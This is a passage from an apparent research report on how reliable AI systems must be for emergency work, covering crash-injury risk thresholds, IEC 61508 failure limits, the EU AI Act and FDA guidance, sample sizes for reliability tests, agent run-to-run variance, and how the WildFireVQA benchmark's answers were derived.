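Enriquez and Lee, of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later tested the threshold in *Predicting Severe Injury in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, using a statistical model built from 13,146 crashed vehicles. After the data were weighted to represent crashes nationally, 2 percent of the vehicles contained someone with a severe or fatal injury. The model ranked vehicles well, with an AUROC of 0.84. But at the 20 percent threshold it flagged only 26 percent of the vehicles with a severe injury, an under-triage rate of 74 percent.

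Another algorithm did much better at the same threshold. HMP Global Learning Network's *Advanced Automatic Crash Notification* reports that it had a sensitivity of 64 percent and a specificity of 96 percent in a study of 924 occupants, when it also had their age and sex. The 20 percent rule determines when a service acts on an estimate, but how many injuries the service misses also depends on how accurate the estimates are.

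Enriquez and Lee also estimated the cost of different thresholds, valuing each prevented death at $6.7 million and each unnecessary trip to a trauma centre at $7,500.

| Risk threshold | Fatally injured occupants flagged | False alarm rate | Yearly benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 0.8% | $2.2 billion |
| 6% | 69% | 6.4% | $3.0 billion |
| 0.8% | 92% | 42% | $0.2 billion |

By their own figures, the net benefit is highest at a threshold of about 6 percent. They call 0.8 percent optimal because it saves the most lives before costs exceed benefits, but their figures put it close to the break-even point. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 0.8 percent would save about 180 more lives a year for an extra $4 billion, or roughly $22 million per life, which is more than three times the value they put on a life.

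The 20 percent threshold still looks too high even though the estimate of lives saved is an upper limit. If the true number were half as large, the best threshold in the analysis would be about 9 percent, and counting the benefit to people who would have survived with lasting injuries would lower it further. Car makers nevertheless kept using the panel's figure. Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues still cited 20 percent as the threshold for urgent transport in *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm*, a project that included General Motors and OnStar.

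A risk threshold can apply to any AI model that outputs a probability, but only if the model is calibrated on the kind of data it will receive in use. Enriquez and Lee trained their model on crash investigators' estimates of the change in speed, which can be up to 23 percent lower than the car's recorder shows. Given recorder data, the model would probably overestimate the risk.

### Failure probabilities in IEC 61508

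IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that act to prevent accidents, such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of failure probabilities. The ranges below come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, and the risk reduction factors from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

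| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 |

The failure probability applies to functions needed less than once a year on average, and the hourly rate applies to those needed more often or running continuously.

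The required level depends on the hazard. Engineers estimate how often the function will be needed and how often an accident would be tolerable, then divide the second number by the first. If a dangerous pressure rise happens once a year and one accident in 200 years is tolerable, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. Authorities, companies or society have to decide what is tolerable, because the standard doesn't.

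A smoke detector network in a fire-prone region is needed far more than once a year, so the hourly failure rate determines whether it qualifies for SIL 1, and missing only 5 percent of fires is not enough. A model that sorts emergency calls and receives one critical call an hour would have to miss fewer than one critical call in 100,000, or about one in 11 years, to reach even SIL 1. No result described so far for an AI system in emergency work comes close to this.

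Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate from past failures how often a part will break, whereas software fails because of how people specified and built it. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reproduces IEC guidance that, in general, engineers can show by numbers that a system meets the ranges only for random hardware failures, and that they need to assess software qualitatively. A certificate for the computer that runs a model therefore doesn't show how often the model misses a fire. A developer can measure the model's miss rate on a representative sample of scenes, but that is a different kind of evidence and requires a very large sample when the permitted rate is very low.

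According to Lundteigen, the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. A trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, so engineers have no complete written specification to check the model against. They also can't review its workings line by line, and its behaviour may be unpredictable in situations the training data didn't cover.

The next edition of the standard would allow some AI. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft divides AI software into classes, which come from ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Broadly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional measures, and no adequate method is known for class III. The standard would apply on its own to class I and together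 with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II. For class III, it would cover only the hardware that runs the algorithms. A large multimodal model is unlikely to be in class I, because its developers can't fully specify or inspect it.

Voting on the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 that gives examples remained a committee draft in April 2026. For now, IEC 61508's method of deriving a limit from a tolerable accident rate is more useful to an emergency service than its ranges. But the method needs care when applied to decision support, because the draft of the new edition doesn't consider in detail the people who are part of a safety system.

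### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes the entry for emergency services, Annex III, point 5(d). That entry covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities among dispatches, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients.

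The Swedish tool that recommends which patient should get the next ambulance would clearly fall under this entry. A smoke camera that only alerts a dispatcher is less clear-cut, because it neither classifies a call nor sends an engine. It would be covered if its software began sending engines by itself. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on point 5(d).

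Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout their use. The developer must state that level and how it was measured in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum, and a system with a high overall accuracy figure could still have a high miss rate. Article 9 is more useful because it requires developers to test against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. A buyer can ask for those thresholds and compare them with the emergency service's own limits.

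Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article sets no minimum time for a check, so a dispatcher could have only three seconds to decide whether to override the system.

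These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products already subject to EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period, so a dispatch centre's existing software may not have to comply in December 2027.

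### Rules and guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose or treat patients, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Exempt software must let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals doesn't qualify for the exemption.

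The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, does not exempt software for time-critical decisions from regulation as a medical device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The smart glasses that recommend a medicine and dose to an ambulance worker would probably count as a device for this reason. This approach is more realistic than a general requirement for human oversight because it does not rely on human review when time is short. The guidance sets no general minimum for sensitivity or specificity. Instead, the FDA assesses the evidence for each device against its intended use.

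The best-known numerical standards from dispatch and fire bodies limit delay rather than errors. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) requires centres to answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standard 1710, for career fire departments, requires the first engine's travel time to be four minutes or less in 90 percent of incidents. An AI system that answers or sorts calls could help a centre meet these standards even if it sent engines to the wrong addresses. APCO International, an association of public safety communications officials, explains crash data and injury predictions to dispatchers, but the 20 percent threshold used for those predictions comes from the CDC panel.

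The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and covers AI in any sector. It sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, identify its risks, measure them and act on the results, but lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. FireRescue1's *AI risk management* (2026) recommends the framework to fire departments for evaluating and overseeing new tools. A department that follows the framework will still have to use its process to choose an acceptable miss rate.

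### Whether AI needs a fixed number

None of these AI rules sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum sensitivity for emergency use. This is a problem for small dispatch centres, which may have nobody who can judge whether a developer's "appropriate" accuracy is good enough. A fixed number would help them reject a poor product, and developers would find it hard to negotiate a weaker one. A fixed number can also be useful when nobody meets it. For example, under-triage was far above 5 percent, and the trauma panel made reducing it an important goal of the 2021 guideline.

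The argument against a fixed number is that it would be wrong for many of the decisions it covered, because base rates and the relative harm of misses and false alarms differ between a city ambulance service and a remote fire station. Limiting only misses would not solve this, since a system can meet the limit by raising an alert every time. A system can also meet an average target while performing poorly for particular groups, such as injured children. A number may stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply, as the 20 percent crash threshold did.

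Regulators would do better to specify what developers must measure and report, while each service sets its limits before it sees the test results. Regulators could require developers to report miss and false alarm rates separately, along with the definition of an event, the base rate in the test and results for the groups most at risk. When Liu and colleagues graded studies of emergency automation, they similarly withheld the top grade from any study that reported no quantitative safety measures, such as error rates, delay or uptime.

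Regulators could still set a fixed legal limit on missed events for a system that acts alone or replaces an existing safeguard, if its use is narrow enough for them to define those events.

| Source | Quantity | Level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma triage targets (Newgard and colleagues) | Under-triage and over-triage | At most 5% and at most 35% | Professional targets |
| Crash notification (CDC) | Risk of severe injury that triggers a warning to 911 | 20% | Expert recommendation |
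| IEC 61508, rare demands (Lundteigen) | Probability of failure when needed | From below 0.1 (SIL 1) to below 0.0001 (SIL 4) | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| IEC 61508, frequent demands (Lundteigen) | Dangerous failures per billion hours | From below 10,000 (SIL 1) to below 10 (SIL 4) | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Accuracy, testing and human oversight | "Appropriate" accuracy, no number | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
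| FDA decision support guidance | Whether a professional can review the recommendation independently | No general error rate | Guidance is not binding, but the law it interprets is |
| NENA call-answering standard | Calls answered within 15 seconds | 90% | Voluntary unless an authority adopts it |
| NFPA 1710 | First engine's travel time within four minutes | 90% of incidents | Voluntary unless an authority adopts it |
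| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks that the organisation identifies | No number | Voluntary |

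## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Once a service has set a limit on misses, it needs evidence that a system stays within it. A developer who reports 99 percent sensitivity may have tested the system on 100 fires or on 10,000, and the smaller test supports a much weaker claim. The number of separate real events in the test matters most.

### Tests without a miss

Suppose a smoke detector misses a share p of fires. It finds any one fire with probability 1 − p, so it finds n separate fires in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance of finding 299 in a row is just under 5 percent, and a worse detector would have an even smaller chance. A tester who sees 299 successes in a row can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. This means that a detector over the limit would pass such a test at most 5 times in 100. For other limits,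 the number of successes needed is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

When p is small, this is close to 3 ÷ p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Real events needed, with no misses | Scenes needed at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 30 million |

A tester using ordinary camera images needs about 30,000 scenes on average to find 299 fires, and about 33,000 to be 95 percent sure of finding that many. Taking fires from an archive is much quicker, and it is valid because the miss rate depends only on scenes with real fires. The service then has to calculate the positive predictive value using its own base rate. But an archive contains only fires that somebody found, so it probably has too few of the fires that are hardest to see.

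Non-events are plentiful, but the limits on false alarms can be much stricter. To show that a system meets the 0.048 percent limit calculated earlier from NIST's weights, testers would need about 6,200 non-events in a row without a false alarm, which is more than twice the number of trials in NIST's test.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. A detector that misses 0.5 percent of fires, half the limit, would pass that test with 299 fires only 22 percent of the time. A tester can get the same assurance from 473 fires with at most one miss, or 628 with at most two. But the tester has to choose the number of fires and allowed misses in advance, because extending the test after every miss gives a bad system more chances to pass.

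### Tests with some misses

When a test includes misses, the tester can calculate a range of plausible miss rates with the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. If m is the observed miss rate among n events, its limits are

[m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A detector that misses 5 of 100 fires has an interval of 2.2 to 11.2 percent, so its true miss rate could be more than twice the observed one. A simpler textbook formula, m ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n), gives 0.7 to 9.3 percent. It also fails completely when there are no misses, because its width shrinks to zero.

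Rearranging the Wilson formula gives the number of events needed to show that the miss rate is below a limit L:

n = z² × L(1 − L) ÷ (L − m)²

The trauma target is to under-triage at most 5 percent of seriously injured patients. If a triage model misses 3 percent of these patients in a test, the test needs to include about 460 of them for the whole confidence interval to fall below 5 percent. If the model misses 4 percent, the test needs about 1,830. Where one patient in ten is seriously injured, the tests would need about 4,600 and 18,300 patients in total.

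### Related cases

These formulas assume that the cases are separate. Frames from the same fire are not, because a detector that misses the smoke in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The within-incident correlation measures how closely such results go together. It is 0 if one frame's result gives no clue to the others, and 1 if all the frames from an incident succeed or fail together. It determines the design effect, the factor by which related cases shrink a sample:

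design effect = 1 + (frames per incident − 1) × within-incident correlation

Suppose a test has 400 frames, 10 from each of 40 incidents, and the correlation between frames from the same incident is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample is 400 ÷ 5.5, or about 73 independent cases. If the detector found smoke in all 400 frames, a tester who ignored the correlation would claim a miss rate below 0.75 percent. With 73 cases, the tester can only claim a rate below about 4 percent.

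Adding more frames from the same incidents hardly helps, because they show the same events. With 250 frames from each of the 40 incidents, the test would have 10,000 frames but an effective sample of only 80, and no number of additional frames from those incidents could raise it further.

If the detector never fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the results. The safe choice is then to count incidents, which gives 40 cases and a limit of about 7 percent. Counting incidents also suits dispatchers better, since they need one early alert per fire rather than a correct label on every frame.

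The ChatGPT Health evaluation shows how severely related test items can reduce the effective sample size. Its figure for clear emergencies rested on two scenarios. The service mostly missed one and mostly caught the other, which implies a correlation of about 0.67, so the 64 responses provide about as much information as three independent cases. An ordinary Wilson interval would put the miss rate between 40 and 63 percent, which is far too narrow because it treats all 64 responses as independent. Zhao and colleagues use clustered intervals, which allow for related items, in their wildfire benchmark.

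### Results by hazard, place, language and visibility

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a reliability figure applies to software working in a particular environment. The same operating system, for example, can be far more reliable at one site than at another. An average over all conditions can therefore hide a serious weakness in some of them.

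Suppose a detector misses 9 of 900 daytime fires and 20 of 100 night fires in a test. Its overall miss rate is 2.9 percent, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.1 percent, so it meets a 5 percent limit. But it misses one in five fires at night, when people are least likely to be awake to call 911.

Testers need a full sample for each condition they make a claim about. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent at each of four levels of visibility takes at least 299 fires per level, or 1,196 in total. A model that handles both video and speech might face three hazards, four districts, two languages and three levels of visibility, and testing all 72 combinations would take more than 21,500 real events. Rare groups are the hardest to test. If 1 percent of a centre's calls are critical and 5 percent of callers speak Vietnamese, the centre would have to go through about 600,000 calls to find 299 critical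 ones in Vietnamese.

No service can test every combination of factors, so it makes more sense to test each factor separately, along with the few combinations that are especially concerning, such as smoke at night. Testers can collect extra cases from rare conditions, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs locally. Where there are still too few cases, the service can keep its existing safeguard. For example, it can send calls in a language with too few test cases straight to an interpreter and a human call-taker.

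The service should also decide beforehand whether the system must pass in every condition or can be approved for only the conditions it passes. If it must pass in every condition, the service has at most a 5 percent chance of approving a system whose miss rate is over the limit in any of them, but it will reject many good systems. A system that misses only 0.1 percent of events in each of four conditions has just a 30 percent chance of detecting all 299 test events in all four. If the service instead approves the system for each condition it passes, some approvals will be due to chance. Among 20 conditions in which the miss rate is just over the limit, the system will pass in about one.

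### Repeated runs

A generative model can give different answers to the same case each time it is run. The best evidence on this comes from studies of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. None of the studies below tested AI on emergency work.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero did not remove the gap. A developer's single reported run may therefore be a lucky one or the best of several.

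One of the agents solved 63.5 percent of tasks in an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 49 percent of the tasks every time and 24 percent never. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would solve only about 10 percent every time. Taking the most common answer from several attempts might help with the other 27 percent of tasks, but not with those the agent never solves.

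Repeats are also a poor substitute for new cases. Running this agent on the 500 tasks ten times instead of once lowers the standard error of its estimated score on similar tasks from about 2.2 points to 1.9. Running it once on 5,000 different tasks would lower the error to about 0.7. A tester who mainly wants an average miss rate should spend the money on new cases and repeat only some of them to measure consistency.

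Other agents have been much less consistent. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 operations research tasks three times each. It passed 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses up to 64 trials per question to separate differences between questions from differences between runs.

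*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. It used twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and resources used | Agents often failed tasks that they could solve; they chose similar actions but in varying order |
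| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and caused tool faults | Most agents coped with faults and new formats; rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Compared agents' stated confidence with their results | Calibration improved in recent models; the ability to tell successes from failures improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare |

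The paper's measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 corresponds to mixed results on about 14 to 20 percent of tasks, and 0.55 to mixed results on about 47 to 70 percent. An early version of the paper wrongly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so its consistency figures were too low.

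Consistent failure scores as high on this measure as consistent success. The weakest agent on the tracker completed 16.7 percent of tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the others. A smoke detector that never raised an alert would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The results for outcome consistency alone are better, since the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores.

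*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) may describe the most relevant experiment for time-critical work, because its agents had deadlines. They had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete four scientific tasks. The researchers also varied the model, the information it received and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42 percent of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The information it received affected its results more than the time limit or model size did. A service should therefore test the exact configuration it will use, and count a late answer as a failure.

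### Chains of steps

A system that handles an emergency call may have to transcribe it, translate it, find the address, assess the urgency and recommend a vehicle. If a system has ten such steps and each independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed in about 60 percent of cases (0.95¹⁰). For all ten to succeed in 95 percent of cases, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

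Steps in a chain rarely fail independently. If each of ten steps succeeds on 95 percent of calls, the whole chain could succeed on as few as 50 percent, if no two steps fail on the same call, or as many as 95 percent, if they always fail together. Suppose 90 percent of calls are clear and each step succeeds on 99 percent of them, while the rest are so noisy that each step succeeds on only 59 percent. Each step then averages 95 percent, but the whole chain succeeds on about 81 percent of calls if steps fail independently within each group.

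Errors can also pass from one step to the next. An address finder that is 95 percent accurate on correct transcripts will do worse on transcripts with wrong street names. Developers can test single steps to find faults, but a claim about the whole system needs a test that runs from the original audio to the recommendation.

When components tend to fail at the same time, a chain that needs all of them to work fails less often than it would if their failures were independent, but a system that uses one as a backup for another fails more often. For example, two detectors that each miss 5 percent of fires would both miss only 0.25 percent if their misses were independent. If haze makes them miss the same fires, that figure could rise to nearly 5 percent.

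### Failure rates too low to test

Testing works well for miss rates of a few percent, but it soon becomes impractical for much lower ones. Littlewood and Strigini considered software that has run for some time without failing, and an assessor who has no other evidence about it. They calculated that

probability of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has only an even chance of running another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to watch it run for a billion.

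Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because testing finds the frequent ones first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining or replacing a model, so a service can't assume that earlier test results still hold after any of these changes.

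Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can process test inputs quickly. If their one-in-a-billion system received one input a month and could process each test input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days. Emergency software can also replay old calls quickly, but there are too few real calls to replay. If a centre receives one critical call an hour, showing that its call-sorting model meets even the lowest IEC 61508 level takes 299,572 different critical calls without a miss. Collecting that many would take 34 years. Simulated calls could supply the rest, but then the result would depend on how realistic they were.

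### What prior evidence and system design can add

Assessors usually have some evidence before they start testing. For example, a service might know that a detector found 300 out of 300 fires in a neighbouring district. If it counts each of those fires as half a local one, it needs only about 150 local successes to support a claim that the detector misses less than 1 percent of fires. The service should set this discount before the local test, since nobody can check it by calculation. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. He warns that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

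Prior evidence can't support an extreme claim unless that evidence is extremely strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance is only 92 percent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines a similar limit on expert confidence. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a system misses fewer than 0.1 percent of events. In the worst case, the system misses every event if the engineer is wrong, so a cautious service should plan for a miss rate of about 1.1 percent.

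Good design can reduce how much anyone has to prove about the AI model. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design in which a complex channel works alongside a second one simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails on 1 percent of demands and there is a 5 percent chance that the simple one is flawed, the chance that both fail is at most 0.05 percent, provided the two probabilities are independent. A dispatch centre could add a fixed rule that sends an ambulance whenever a transcript contains "not breathing". Engineers could check such a rule thoroughly, but it would still fail if the model had transcribed the words wrongly, so the rule needs its own source of information, such as a button for the call-taker.

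According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry's guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater safety had to add separate protection. An emergency service can likewise keep its phone lines and call-takers, so that the AI model only has to meet a miss rate that the service can verify by testing.

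The service then has to measure how often the model and the older safeguard fail on the same event. Smoke in a remote canyon at night may not show up on camera, and there may be nobody nearby to report it. Multiplying the two miss rates would make the combined system look much safer there than it is.

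## How benchmarks with encoded answers are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, each with an encoded answer that is treated as correct. A benchmark for fire detection, for example, might contain hundreds of past scenes, each labeled as showing a fire or not. The score measures how often a model's answers match the encoded answers, so its meaning depends on where the encoded answers came from.

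### Where the answers come from

Sensor readings are the most direct source of a benchmark's answers. A thermal camera records how hot each part of a scene is, and a drone's satellite positioning records the drone's height. These readings don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only what the instrument can detect. A thermal camera can't distinguish a burning log from an exhaust pipe at the same temperature, and it can miss a fire under thick tree cover.

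Test designers can also fix the layout of a scene before they make the image, for example by placing two fires and a trapped person in a virtual building. They then know every answer, including what smoke hides in the picture. However, the picture may not closely resemble a real fire, and if an AI model draws it, it may not follow the layout.

A simulator can also supply correct answers for events that change over time. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin) uses a simulated fire that spreads across a grid, with 500 scenarios and 3,000 prompts. Testers can read the correct answer from the simulator's state at any step. They can also rerun a fire to see what a different decision would have led to, which is impossible with a real one. How realistic the answers are depends on the simulator's rules for how fire spreads.

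Official records describe real events, such as when a flood began and how many people it killed. They omit whatever nobody reported, and their totals can depend on who counted and when. Records of decisions, such as the staffing numbers in the wildfire benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, show only what managers chose to do.

People can answer questions that no instrument can, such as whether a fire engine could get down a damaged road. But they see only what is in the picture, and experts often disagree. Four emergency clinicians labelled the test notes for *CDR-Agent*, a system that picks which medical decision rules apply to an injured patient. *CDR-Agent* (2025) counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the four sets of labels. This avoids penalising defensible answers, but it makes the test easier wherever the clinicians disagree, because if two would apply a rule and two wouldn't,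 either answer is counted as correct.

Annotators sometimes label things that nobody can observe. The benchmark in *What Will Happen Next* (2026) has 4,300 hypothetical emergencies, each with 14 ways it might develop. Annotators labelled the most likely one, along with probabilities and the severity of the losses. A model with a high score would share the annotators' expectations, but nobody could check whether those expectations were right, because the emergencies are hypothetical.

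Labelling with another AI model is the cheapest method and can cover hundreds of thousands of items. The labelling model may make the same mistakes as the models under test, and where its label is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. Unless the labels are corrected by people or with sensor data, the score measures agreement with the labelling model.

### From temperatures to hotspots in WildFireVQA

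Many benchmarks combine several of these sources. *WildFireVQA* (Habibpour, Alipour Talemi and colleagues, 2026) used sensors, formulas, AI models and people to label 6,097 pairs of drone images. The images come from three prescribed burns, which are fires that crews light deliberately under controlled conditions. Each pair consists of a colour photograph and a thermal image of the same scene, and a separate file gives the temperature at every thermal pixel.

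The benchmark has the same 34 questions for every pair, which makes 207,298 in total. The researchers started with about 50 questions generated by AI models, removed those that couldn't be answered from the images, and added some written by experts. Six of the final questions are yes-or-no, and the rest have two to seven options. The questions range from whether smoke is visible to how much danger the drone is in.

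Several answers depend on how many hotspots a frame contains. A program finds these in five steps:

1. It marks every pixel at 200 °C or above as hot.
2. It groups hot pixels that touch one another, including at the corners.
3. It works out how much ground a pixel covers from the drone's height above the ground: pixel width = 2 × height × tan(θ ÷ 2) ÷ W. Here θ is the camera's angle of view, 61 degrees, and W is the number of pixels across the image.
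4. It multiplies the number of pixels in each group by the area of one pixel, then finds the radius of a circle with the same total area: radius = √(area ÷ π).
5. It keeps a group as a hotspot only if this radius is at least 0.75 metres and the group has at least 5 pixels.

Habibpour and colleagues chose a threshold of 200 °C to pick out flame fronts and burning trees but not warm ground. The threshold also excludes smouldering material below 200 °C. The size limits remove sensor noise and single embers.

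### One frame worked through

In an invented example, a drone 100 metres above the ground takes a thermal image 640 pixels wide and 512 high. Each pixel covers a patch of ground 2 × 100 × tan(30.5°) ÷ 640 = 0.184 metres across, with an area of 0.034 square metres. The image has three groups of hot pixels.

| Group | Pixels | Ground area | Radius | Hotspot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 30.5 m² | 3.12 m | Yes |
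| B | 120 | 4.1 m² | 1.14 m | Yes |
| C | 40 | 1.4 m² | 0.66 m | No |

Group C has eight times the minimum number of pixels, but it is too small on the ground. At this height, a group needs at least 53 pixels to count. The five-pixel rule matters only when the drone is more than about 320 metres up, so in practice the radius decides nearly every case. The answer key therefore leaves out a burning patch of more than a square metre, which a fire crew might well want to know about.

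These areas are approximate. The formula assumes that the camera points straight down. It also combines a diagonal angle of view with the image's width, which makes each pixel in this frame about 28 percent too wide.

Suppose the hottest pixel in A is at 520 °C, the hottest in B is at 310 °C, and the centres of the two groups are 200 pixels (37 metres) apart. Further formulas give the encoded answers.

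| Question | Calculation | Encoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there active hotspots? | Two groups pass the size rule | Yes |
| Are there isolated heat sources far from the main fire? | 37 m apart; the limit is 30 m | Yes |
| How are the hotspots distributed? | Two hotspots more than 20 m apart count as a line | Linear |
| How consistent is their intensity? | 520 °C and 310 °C | Different |
| How much of the scene exceeds 200 °C? | 1,060 of 327,680 pixels, or 0.3% | Under 5% |

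The answer key describes the same two patches both as a line and as a main fire with an isolated heat source. A person might call them scattered, but a model that gave that answer would be scored as wrong. Formulas keep the labels consistent from frame to frame, but the researchers may define those labels differently than a firefighter would.

### What Gemini answered and what people checked

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered all 34 questions for every pair of images. Its prompt contained both images and a temperature summary, including the highest and lowest temperatures and the percentages of pixels above 200 and 400 °C. Habibpour and colleagues then studied its answers and divided the questions into three groups.

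The researchers could calculate the answers to the first group of questions. They give formulas for about eight of these, on hotspots, temperatures and the drone's height above the ground. They calculated the height by subtracting the ground elevation, taken from a radar survey, from the altitude in the photograph's metadata. To count emergency vehicles, they used a separate AI object detector, because language models can miscount.

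The second group contained questions that were hard for Gemini and that no formula could answer, such as how dry the vegetation was and how much of it had burned. People spent extra effort on these labels, and experts checked them. Gemini was nearly always right on the third group, which included whether smoke was visible. Gemini therefore produced the initial answers to about three quarters of the 34 questions.

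According to the paper, people inspected all the labels, and software then searched for contradictions. For example, the formula that locates the most intense hotspot has no size rule. If group C were the only hot patch in a frame, the formula would locate a hotspot even though the frame was labeled as having none, and the software would flag the conflict. The software also compared overlapping frames to check that their answers agreed. Errors probably remain in the hardest questions, since *FlameVQA* (Habibpour, Spodnik and colleagues, 2026) found that one human annotator agreed with only 71 percent of similar labels on seven of them.

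### Scores by type of input

Habibpour and colleagues tested four open models, giving each either the colour photograph or the thermal image. They ran each test with and without temperature statistics in the prompt.

| Model | Colour photograph | Colour and statistics | Thermal image | Thermal and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3% | 54.8% | 33.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 52.7% | 51.9% | 38.7% | 41.2% |
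| MiniCPM-V2 | 49.5% | 45.7% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 45.8% | 47.7% | 34.2% | 39.2% |

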